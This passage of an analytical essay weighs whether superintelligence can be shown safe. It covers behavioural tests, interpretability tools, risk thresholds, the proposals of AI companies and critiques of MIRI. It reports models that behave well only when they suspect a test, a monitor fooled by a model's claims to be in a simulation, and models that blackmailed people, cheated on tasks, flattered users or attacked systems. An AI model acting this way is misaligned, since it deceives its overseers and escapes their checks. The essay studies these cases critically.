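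Arvan's conclusion is still too strong. The serious worry is that a system behaves well only when it suspects a test or lacks power, and the endless other hypotheses add little to that worry. Researchers can partly test this hypothesis, even though they can't bring forward Goodman's date. They can add or remove the clues a model might use and see whether its behaviour changes, as peralice did with a single line. This works for clues that people can think of and imitate, but a superintelligence might rely on others, and it might be impossible to fool it into thinking it had gained power.

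### Evidence from inside the model

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model behaves well only during tests. If it recognises every test, a clean record doesn't lower that chance, because a deceptive model and an honest one would both pass. Suppose researchers also have a tool that examines the model's internal workings and raises an alarm for 90 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of honest ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 10 per cent to about 1.2 per cent. Even an imperfect tool could therefore provide more evidence than any number of further behavioural tests, and developers could cite its results in a safety case.

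The reasoning that models write down as they work is the easiest evidence to read, but it can mislead. In the most serious incident, one of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because it treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true. When researchers hid the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only what had happened, it flagged about half. Anthropic also concedes that it was wrong to rely only on what its models wrote when it first said what they had believed.

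Other tools examine the numbers inside the network. Anthropic used one that translates them into paragraphs of ordinary language, and another that scores how strongly they resemble the pattern that usually comes before a given word. The tools gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes sounded more certain than its internal state justified. But the first tool's paragraphs can include invented details, and the second gives only single words. For now, the company trusts what models write and how they answer questions more than these tools, largely because researchers have more experience interpreting words.

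Such tools could eventually let researchers find the internal state that represents "this is a test", switch it off, and compare a model's behaviour with and without it. That would measure the effect that cheema says is missing from Anthropic's report, without anyone having to build a test realistic enough to fool the model.

The weak point in the example above is the 90 per cent figure. To measure how often a tool catches deceptive models, researchers need models they know to be deceptive, and at present they mostly have to make these themselves. A tool that catches planted deception might miss deception that arose by itself in training, or that takes a different form in a more capable system. Arvan's problem therefore applies to the tool too, because it has been right in only a finite number of cases, none involving a superintelligence.

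## Who has to show what before superintelligence is built

Neither proofs nor tests can yet establish whether a superintelligence would be safe, so people have to decide what should happen while the evidence is insufficient. One demand is that alignment researchers guarantee they will find a solution. A very different demand is that anyone who wants to build a superintelligence first show that that particular system is safe enough.

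### A promised solution and a safe system

In medicine, nobody expects cancer researchers to guarantee a cure, but regulators won't let a company sell a new drug until trials have shown that it is safe and effective. If no drug passes, patients don't get a new treatment, but the researchers haven't broken any promise.

The first demand is just as unreasonable for alignment. People can't promise the result of research they haven't done, and a programme with a one in ten chance of success could be well worth funding. But it doesn't follow that developers may build a superintelligence without showing that it is safe. Someone who argues that it is unfair to ask AI companies for evidence of safety, because no science offers guarantees, has answered only the first demand.

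Rejecting the first demand makes the second more pressing. Suppose a company starts training a superintelligence before it has a way to align it, because it expects to find one by the time training ends. The plan is safe only if the research succeeds in time, and nobody can promise that it will.

A system without evidence of safety may still be safe. Testing a steel rod doesn't make it stronger, but a mechanic who fits an untested rod to a car's steering is reckless even if the rod holds. The second demand is about what builders may do given what they know.

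A company would also have to provide some of the evidence before training. Evidence about a drug is due before it is sold, but a superintelligence could do harm earlier, inside the company's own data centre. There would be no system to test yet, but the company could show how its earlier models behaved, how well it could contain the new one, and which warning signs would make it stop.

### Risks that aviation and nuclear regulators accept

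American and European aviation regulators advise that any failure that would destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. They based this figure on the record of older airliners, which had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided that rate equally among them.

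The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for the chance that a reactor's core suffers severe damage. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency recommended one in 100,000 for new plants. The actual rate so far has been higher, at about one per 4,000 reactor-years. In about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, at least five power reactors have had severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima.

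Greenblatt forecasts a 7 per cent risk of existential catastrophe from AI in a well-coordinated world. A reactor at the American benchmark for core damage would take about 700 years to accumulate the same risk, and core damage may kill nobody. By the standards of either industry, nobody should build a superintelligence at such a risk.

However, these figures don't simply carry over to AI, because how much risk is acceptable depends on what people give up by refusing it. Regulators could ask for one in a billion because manufacturers could meet it at a bearable cost and passengers could keep using older aircraft in the meantime.

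### Building now or waiting

Suppose a superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *p* and would otherwise immediately end nearly all deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, so a year's delay would result in about that many deaths. This assumption strongly favours building now.

If *p* is 20 per cent, building now saves 80 per cent of people on average. If another year of research would reduce *p* to 19 per cent, waiting saves 0.9925 × 0.81, or about 80.4 per cent. Waiting is slightly better. In general, if a year's wait reduces the risk by *d*, it is worthwhile when

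*d* > 0.0075 × (1 − *p*), approximately.

*d* has to be above 0.6 percentage points if the risk is 20 per cent, but only above about 0.08 points if the risk is 90 per cent, because building now would then probably save nobody.

If the risk falls by a fixed share of its current value every year, it is worth waiting until it drops below a certain level before building. The table gives this level and the time the risk takes to reach it from 20 per cent. The last two columns also count the future people a catastrophe would prevent from ever living, assuming 1,000 of them for each person alive today.

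| Yearly fall in the risk | Build below (people alive now) | Wait | Build below (future people too) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of its value | 43% | None | 0.075% | About 560 years |
| 10 per cent of its value | 7% | 10 years | 0.0075% | 75 years |
| 50 per cent of its value | 1.5% | 4 years | 0.0015% | 14 years |

The answer depends more on how people count future generations than on anything else here. Dalrymple's 12-year pause would cut the risk from about 5 to 2 per cent. If only people alive now count, building at once saves 95 per cent of them, while the pause saves about 90 per cent. The pause is clearly better if future people are counted as they are in the table.

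The very long waits are less realistic than they look, because humanity faces other dangers in the meantime. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from another cause that a superintelligence would have prevented. The level for building in the first row then rises from 0.075 to about 1.1 per cent, even with future people included.

Progress may also be uneven. Suppose the risk stayed at 50 per cent for nine years and then fell to 5 per cent because of one new idea. Someone who looked only one year ahead would build immediately and save half of humanity on average, while waiting ten years would save 88 per cent. This matters because Yudkowsky thinks a few simple missing ideas may account for much of the difficulty.

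The comparison depends on the risk, *p*, and on how fast it falls. Researchers disagree enormously about the first, and nobody has measured the second. The comparison is mainly useful for showing what someone must believe to favour building now. Someone who gives future generations much weight must believe that the risk is already tiny, that it is hardly falling, or that delay brings dangers of its own.

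### Bostrom's paper on timing

Early in 2026, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same choice in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considering only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give people about 1,400 more years on average. Someone who has 50 years left and cares only about their own expected lifespan should then prefer a superintelligence to none if the risk of it killing them is below 1 − 50/1,400, or about 96 per cent, which is close to the figure critics singled out.

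In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that the paper gives no value to future people. On that view, everyone should accept worldwide infertility in exchange for one extra second of life each. Mowshowitz also rejects the 1,400-year figure. Replacing it with 140 years lowers the highest acceptable risk to 64 per cent.

Another critic in the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, points out that besides long lives, people alive today want their children to be happy and the world not to end. This is a strong objection because it applies even if only existing people's interests count. Mowshowitz reports that when people were asked what risk they would accept, a majority gave a figure below 1 per cent.

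Hardly anyone spends much of their wealth on research into ageing, but this is less convincing evidence that people don't value extra centuries very highly, because they may doubt that their money would achieve anything.

Bostrom replied that the paper deliberately takes a narrow point of view, and that he would not argue that this view is the correct one. The paper therefore belongs in the comparison above, with the columns for people alive now, but it does not bear on what builders have to show. The 96 per cent figure also comes from comparing superintelligence with never having it. When people can wait while the risk falls, the acceptable risk can be much lower, as the table shows. In Bostrom's models, the best course is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

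### The case against a strict standard

Delay causes deaths. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a superintelligence would be safe, a regulator who holds it back for a decade may be responsible for hundreds of millions of deaths. Those deaths would be as real as deaths from an accident, even though the victims would be hard to identify.

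Supporters of a strict standard can reply that AI systems well short of superintelligence may find many of these cures. In that case the delay would do far less harm, though supporters can't reasonably say it would do none.

A strict standard may also increase the total risk if it delays only careful developers. Suppose a careful developer could build now at a risk of 10 per cent, or in a year at 9 per cent. If it waits, there is a 5 per cent chance that a careless rival builds first, at a risk of 50 per cent. The total risk from waiting is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 50, or about 11 per cent, so building now is safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Its other two reasons are AI's benefits and Amodei's belief that people can build it safely.

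This calculation assumes that the careful developer's system would stop the rival. If it wouldn't, the rival's risk remains and hurrying only adds to the total risk. If an agreement stopped the rival, waiting would again be better. The argument is therefore strong against one company or country holding back alone, but it also supports rules that bind everyone. Amodei uses it that way when he warns that a single company breaking ranks could endanger the public (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

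Finally, the standard may be impossible to meet. Testing is too limited for a developer to show that a superintelligence had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing disaster, even if that were true. Such a requirement would amount to a permanent ban. Companies would have little reason to invest in meeting the standard and strong reasons to get it repealed, which might leave no standard at all.

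Strict standards, like a permanent version of MIRI's halt, would make people lose something only if some superintelligences would be safe. Even then, opponents of those standards couldn't avoid the loss by picking a system to build at random, since most of the systems might be lethal.

### The case for a strict standard

Regulation of superintelligence is easier to correct if it is too strict than if it is too lenient. Under rules that are too strict, many people die who could have lived, but the survivors can change the rules, whereas rules that are too lenient might leave no survivors to change them. Counting expected deaths captures part of this difference only if the count includes the people who would have lived later.

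Builders would also impose the risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. A patient can accept dangerous surgery for the chance of a longer life, but can't make that choice for other people. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the builders, who also know most about their systems and gain most from going ahead.

For the same reason, builders are poor judges of whether they have met it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. This is a reason to have someone else check Anthropic's safety claims, though it doesn't show that they are false.

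A strict standard needn't be as strict as one in a billion. It could require evidence that developers might realistically obtain, such as a safety case that independent experts had tried hard to break, and become stricter as methods improved. Judging the evidence is the harder problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) expects such judgements to remain contested because the science of risk assessment is so immature. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland was writing, prefers for now to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials can enforce such a limit without deciding whether any particular model is safe.

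### Three proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies made their own proposals. Amodei outlined a US law. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits that all leading developers would share.

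| Proposal | What would count as enough | Who judges | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Broad scientific agreement and strong public support | Not specified | Nobody develops superintelligence |
| Amodei | Company risk assessments and outside tests that reveal no unacceptable risk | Government, with licensed testers | Government may block training, internal use or release |
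| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards for the next level of capability | Not specified | Developers stay below that level |

The *Statement* asks for "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", rather than a proof or a numerical standard. Scientists could reach that consensus through any mixture of theory, tests and understanding, so the condition could be met even if nobody can prove that a superintelligence is aligned. It is plainly unmet today, because estimates of the risk differ widely. The *Statement* doesn't specify which scientists count or how many must agree, and a consensus can be wrong. The advantage of requiring one is that a company can't meet the condition just by being confident in its own work.

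The second condition, "strong public buy-in", deals with how much risk to accept, which scientific evidence can't settle.

Amodei would require companies to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin training it and again when they begin using it internally. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model for dangers including loss of control, and evaluators inside the company would have roughly the same access as employees. This goes well beyond his position in January 2026, when he wanted transparency laws first and binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised that sequence as far too slow for the dangers he described.

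The new proposal still differs from drug regulation in how it treats unclear evidence. Amodei writes that the government could block models that "present an unacceptable risk to the public", which suggests that a company may go ahead if the evidence is unclear, whereas a drug company would have to wait. He also gives no figure for an unacceptable risk, saying only that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely.

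That last commitment requires evidence of danger before development stops, whereas the second demand requires evidence of safety before it starts. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that careful work can make the risk acceptable. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. The AI Futures Project wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely.

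Anthropic has voluntarily delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Anthropic therefore decides for itself whether it has made enough progress to start training.

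Lifland estimates that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If it postpones the benefits equally and the risk is 10 per cent, the delay would have to reduce that risk by only about 0.005 percentage points to save more people alive today than die because of it. Amodei also suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two months.

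Altman and Brockman put the burden more clearly on builders. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes their proposal, under which developers would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and passing each level would require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". Developers would measure capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity could help decide when a company has to show its safeguards, but it doesn't measure whether they work.

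The first level would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post doesn't specify where that level lies, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the present version, because each company could decide for itself that its safeguards were sufficient. It is too harsh on the principle, though, since a real duty to demonstrate safety would be a limit.

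OpenAI also warns that even with "perfectly aligned AI", something vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If so, a guarantee of alignment would not be enough to justify passing a level. Builders would also have to show that people could still understand and correct the system.

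### Doubts inside the companies

Six days before these two proposals, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed that the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

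The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no survey figure for "many", so it can't show what most employees think. Some of the sources may also be from outside the companies. But employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, and their doubts conflict with their employers' commercial interests. The report is therefore useful evidence that the companies have not yet convinced even their own staff.

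It gives no standard that the doubters would accept. Those who think the problem is fixable would presumably want a working method of control, which researchers have not found. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then fail. Someone who believes this won't accept good behaviour in tests as enough evidence, and would need to know why the model behaves well.

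Some people at the companies have discussed keeping the most advanced models for internal use. This would prevent outsiders from misusing them, but it would not protect anyone from a model that escaped or sabotaged the company's research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. A requirement that applies only at release would come too late if a superintelligence could escape during training.

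## Whether the absence of a guarantee undermines MIRI's authority

MIRI wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence. After more than 20 years of work on alignment, it has no solution and doesn't promise that anyone will find one. Some critics think this gives people little reason to listen to it. But MIRI could have authority in three different ways:

- People may believe its warning that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone.
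- Donors and researchers may support its research.
- Governments may follow its advice.

An organisation can deserve one of these without the others. A seismologist might be right that a city faces a severe earthquake, but have a hopeless plan for preventing it and know nothing about evacuation. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) took a similar view of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. A post on its blog accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but did not rate the institute as a strong opportunity for donors.

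### Money and talent for research

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, later explained this judgement at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), which criticised both the institute's goal and the way it worked. The institute then hoped to develop a theory of "Friendly" AI, and an AI that followed the theory, before anyone else built a superintelligence.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its AI would be safe, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people. He still thought that switching the AI on would be more than 90 per cent likely to end in disaster, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He was complaining that the institute would trust a guarantee too much, which is almost the opposite of complaining that it had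 none. Yudkowsky and Soares have since moved towards his view, and now doubt that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe.

Karnofsky preferred AI "tools", which would suggest a plan without carrying it out, as a map program suggests a route. A system administrator replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that once a program answers questions reliably, administrators let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done the same with language models, which supports the administrator's objection.

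Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were more damaging to its case for donations. He found its arguments unclear, its endorsements unimpressive, and its goals too vague to measure progress against. Its supporters seemed to think they were unusually rational, and he suggested they test this by achieving something outsiders would recognise, such as a commercially useful invention. In 2009 the institute had also lost about $119,000 to theft, more than a fifth of its budget for the year. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, conceded that the objections were either correct, especially about past competence, or not yet clearly answered by the institute.

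By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that reviewed MIRI's research in detail. MIRI submitted five recent results, four of them as papers. It had not yet written up the fifth, logical induction. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, and eight outside academics assessed the papers. The reviewers mostly found the work technically difficult but unimpressive, with one clear exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor.

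MIRI had predicted that reviewers with limited time would probably not be impressed, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the review was weak evidence against the research, but donors still had little evidence in its favour. The advisers also agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. This judgement looks very good ten years later, because the leading AI systems are all large neural networks.

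Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year and gave MIRI $500,000 instead, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant to date. One reason for making the smaller grant was that few people were qualified to judge the research, so Open Philanthropy's review might be wrong. Another was that MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail. Open Philanthropy also thought it useful for some researchers to concentrate on how standard approaches could fail. None of these reasons required MIRI to guarantee a solution.

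Open Philanthropy then increased its support for MIRI. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy later added about $2.65 million over two years.

Karnofsky had become much more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published in the same month that MIRI announced the grant, Karnofsky (2016) explains that he had once assumed experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, but later concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He had also become more hopeful about projects that rely on reasoning and get little feedback. He therefore took the danger seriously while his organisation still had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

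Four years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about, the search for another way to build powerful AI, had "largely failed". MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year. It held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because it wanted firmer plans first.

A record like this should affect donors' decisions much more than the lack of a guarantee should. Suppose a donor thinks a research approach has a 20 per cent chance of being fruitful. The donor also thinks a fruitful approach has an 80 per cent chance of producing impressive results within three years, and an unfruitful one has a 10 per cent chance. If three years pass without such results, the chance that the approach is fruitful falls to about 5 per cent. A donor who insisted on a guarantee would have rejected the approach at the start, when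 a 20 per cent chance may have been well worth funding.

A MIRI employee, speaking personally, recently said the organisation suits donors who accept many failed projects in the hope of an occasional big success. The employee called the failed project the right bet, and counted MIRI's earlier theoretical work and the 2025 book as successes. Funding long shots is reasonable, but any failure can look like a good bet afterwards, so donors can judge such an organisation better if it says beforehand what would count as success.

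### What the failure shows about alignment

In one online discussion, a commenter cited MIRI's two decades of failure as evidence that alignment is hard. A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that MIRI had failed partly because it was confused about the problem.

Soares did not know whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI carried it out badly, the failure is little evidence about alignment. If the problem was hard, the failure supports MIRI's warning. But if the theory was wrong, the warning is less credible to the extent that it relies on the same theory.

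MIRI's failure to solve alignment is only weak evidence that it is unsolvable. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that alignment is solvable and that, if it is, a small institute had a 5 per cent chance of solving it by now. Learning that the institute failed should lower the 50 per cent only to about 49. The whole field has also been small. By one 2023 estimate, about 300 technical researchers were working on AI safety, compared with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine-learning research.

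Ellen makes a more basic objection: if alignment is unsolvable, the alignment community is not viable. Ellen also complains that researchers give little argument for calling it solvable, which is fair criticism of anyone who recruits people or raises money by promising that a solution exists. Another critic adds that such promises may encourage companies to continue with dangerous systems because they expect somebody to solve alignment in time.

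But Ellen's conclusion applies only to attempts to align a superintelligence. Research on monitoring and correcting weaker systems could still be useful. A proof that no aligned superintelligence could exist would also strengthen MIRI's warning and the case for a halt. It makes sense for a field that mostly looks for solutions to pay a few people to look for impossibility results, which could save the others from wasting years.

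### What MIRI owes to other researchers

MIRI still doubted other approaches after it lost hope in its own. In 2020 it said that its research leadership remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals in the field. In 2021 Yudkowsky went further and described most alignment work as fake, pointless or predictable.

An alignment researcher objected in an online comment that MIRI was applying a double standard. The commenter said that researchers who work with neural networks normally explain how they hope their work will help, while MIRI dismissed nearly all of it without explaining what was wrong with each approach. The commenter argued that anyone who says everybody is doomed should have to show why none of this work will ever lead to alignment. The commenter later apologised for the tone and accepted that some of the criticism had misrepresented MIRI.

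A MIRI employee replied that Yudkowsky's main point was how little the field had achieved compared with the size of the problem. Another reader compared the field to people trying to build a bridge to the Moon. Stronger metals would let them build higher, but no metal could make the plan work because the Moon moves relative to the Earth, and a critic can point this out without testing each new alloy.

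This is a good defence if MIRI can identify something that makes a whole class of approaches fail. Its best candidate is the argument that methods tested on weak systems have to work on the first system strong enough to take over. But Leike and Greenblatt hope that AI systems people can still control will do much of the research before that point. MIRI has to show why this is unlikely to succeed, and a general remark that alignment is difficult isn't enough.

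How much MIRI has to show depends on what it wants people to do. It can reasonably warn that nobody has shown any method to be adequate, because that leaves companies with the burden of showing that their systems are safe. But if it tells a young researcher that a particular approach is worthless, it needs an argument about that approach. The 2021 commenter had mentored three people who thought they needed advanced mathematics to contribute to alignment, although they could already do useful work. If MIRI was wrong about which research mattered, its influence may have wasted some of the field's scarce talent.

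The critics can't fairly demand a guarantee from MIRI, because no rival programme, including Leike's, offers one. Rejecting every programme without a guarantee would leave nobody working on the problem. But some programmes may be better than others. If two surgeons both refuse to guarantee success, a patient should still prefer the one whose patients usually recover.

### The charge that MIRI's theory is unfalsifiable

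Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and their critics tell them this will destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that Yudkowsky and Soares have no evidence for their central claim. The founders have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but their argument deserves an answer. It runs roughly as follows:

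1. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that current training methods will give AI systems goals very different from human ones.
2. Such a theory should make predictions about the systems that already exist.
3. Existing systems mostly behave well, and many people use them every day in situations that were not in their training data.
4. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to appear friendly.
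5. If good behaviour can't count against the theory, and it makes no other predictions about existing systems, nobody can test it before a superintelligence exists.

Barnett and colleagues call this approach "more theology than science". They compare step 4 to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. This is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

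The comparison leaves out the effect of training. If an office had dismissed everyone who didn't bring cookies, nobody could tell from the cookies which of the remaining staff were generous. Developers similarly train a model until it behaves in a friendly way, so friendly behaviour is weaker evidence of friendly goals in a model than in a person, though this is not evidence that the model is hostile.

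One reader of the essay defended arguments that rely on logic rather than experiments. If someone can describe how an AI could deceive its trainers in a way that today's models can't, the reader argued, there is reason to worry about future models. Such an argument can show that a danger is plausible, but not that disaster is nearly certain.

Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence. Online material for their book lists cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated on programming tasks, flattered users or expressed antisemitic views. Barnett and colleagues reply that these faults are all recognisably human, and rare. But a superintelligence with ordinary human faults could still be very dangerous. Another reader pointed out that people would have reason to fear even a superintelligent human, who might want things that others don't.

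If these cases count in favour of the theory, good behaviour has to count against it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose someone puts the chance of disaster at 80 per cent before an audit of a new model, and considers good and bad results equally likely. If a bad result would raise the figure to 90 per cent, a good result must lower it to 70, because the average of the two has to equal the original 80. Someone who would stay at 80 after a good result can't consistently go up to 90 after a bad one.

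A different reply is that two theories can't be tested against each other if they make the same predictions until it is too late. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both expect models to behave well until they are strong enough to take over. Good behaviour today then wouldn't favour either view, and both would have to rely on other reasons, such as how well their past predictions turned out.

The two sides make somewhat different predictions. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making models safer by finding and fixing problems, and they point out that language models have become much easier to control since GPT-1. MIRI expects AI systems to pursue goals their developers did not choose, and expects fixes to fail once the systems are capable enough.

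The events of 2026 gave both sides some support. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems, and in a later test it misbehaved severely much more often than two newer models did. Better evidence would be a record of how often each new generation of models breaks rules in ways that its usual monitors miss. If that rate kept falling as models became more capable, MIRI ought to become less confident.

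Yudkowsky has sometimes named observations that would surprise him. In 2016 he commented on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan about an AI that could pass as human in an hour-long conversation, however hard the judge tried to expose it. He said he would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life were still going on two years after such an AI appeared, or if one appeared at all before the end of the world.

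This prediction is falsifiable but has not clearly failed, because a skilled judge could probably still expose today's models within an hour with tasks that most people find easy. But AI has come much closer to passing than one would expect if disaster had to come first, which counts somewhat against the view behind the prediction. The comment is also mainly about how fast AI would become dangerous, so it is not the test of training methods that Barnett and colleagues ask for.

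Barnett and colleagues also give a positive reason to doubt the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people desires that would have been hard to predict, such as a taste for ice cream. But evolution can shape a brain only through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think a trained model will want roughly what its developers trained it to want. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with evolution, but it is less reassuring about an AI that gains far more power than it had in training and that its developers can't correct.

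### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky answers the demand for predictions by saying that it can be easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. A person playing chess against Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can be sure it will win. MIRI thinks people are in a similar position with superintelligence.

Barnett has called this a cop-out, since distant events are usually harder to forecast than near ones. He also questions the comparison with chess. A chess game has two players who want opposite results, and the rules define winning. With AI, there may be many systems and groups of people, some of which could cooperate. An AI that got most of what it wanted might also leave people alive.

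The end is sometimes easier to predict than the steps leading to it. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody can tell whether it will decay in the next minute, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in 10^18. Chemists can often work out what a reaction will produce without knowing every intermediate step. In these cases, people know of something that makes almost every path lead to the same end.

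A theory that predicts an outcome usually also predicts something about what happens along the way. Someone who starts with 1,000 such atoms should find about 500 left after a minute. If 990 were left, the half-life would almost certainly be wrong, and so would the forecast for the hour. Likewise, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it should be next month. People who trust climate forecasts for 2100 more than weather forecasts for two months from now still expect climate scientists to forecast the average temperature in 2040.

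It is therefore reasonable to ask MIRI what its theory implies about how AI systems will behave before superintelligence arrives, but not when it will arrive or which company will build it. A MIRI employee recently answered that the organisation had long predicted deception, cheating and unintended drives, and that these are now appearing. This answer would be more convincing if MIRI had also said in advance how common these problems would be, or what would happen when developers tried to remove them.

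Yudkowsky was sceptical of neural networks for years, and critics say that the arrival of language models should have changed MIRI's conclusions more than it did. The employee replied that the kind of AI was never essential, because any sufficiently powerful system would be hard to align. A wrong guess about neural networks does little direct harm to that argument. But the argument then has to hold for every way of building a superintelligence, including ways that Yudkowsky failed to foresee. Being nearly certain of that requires much stronger reasons than regarding superintelligence as a serious danger.

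### Advice to governments

MIRI later changed its main purpose. Its chief executive, Malo (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI then put most of its effort into policy and public communication, including the 2025 book. A reader of the update asked how confident MIRI was that a basic research organisation could make a difference in policy.

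The danger of AI justifies a halt only if governments can enforce it, if it would reduce the risk, and if that reduction would outweigh the halt's drawbacks. Knowing how proofs fail, or why an AI might deceive its trainers, is little help with inspecting data centres or negotiating with China.

Barnett accepts part of MIRI's warning but rejects its advice. He has put the risk of human extinction from AI this century at below 20 per cent, which could still be considerable, but he opposes a halt because he thinks it would delay large benefits and hardly reduce the risk. He expects the main problems to appear after people have gradually handed over control to AI, and doubts that anyone could solve them in advance. He could be wrong about how much a delay would achieve, but MIRI's arguments about the goals of a superintelligence don't show that he is.

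MIRI wants a halt to last until people have solved alignment, and its own failure to solve it is some reason to expect this to take a long time. That failure gives governments no reason to let companies build a superintelligence in the meantime, but it does mean they should consider whether they could maintain a halt for decades and who would do the research during it.

How MIRI communicates also matters more now than when it mainly did research. It wants governments to act, so it needs to avoid alienating the experts whom officials will consult. In 2016 Open Philanthropy thought that MIRI's undiplomatic way of talking about alignment had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Officials don't have to take MIRI's word for much of what it proposes, though. Engineers can check whether inspectors could find undeclared AI chips, and diplomats can judge whether rival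 states would sign the agreement, without deciding whether MIRI's mathematics was worth the money.
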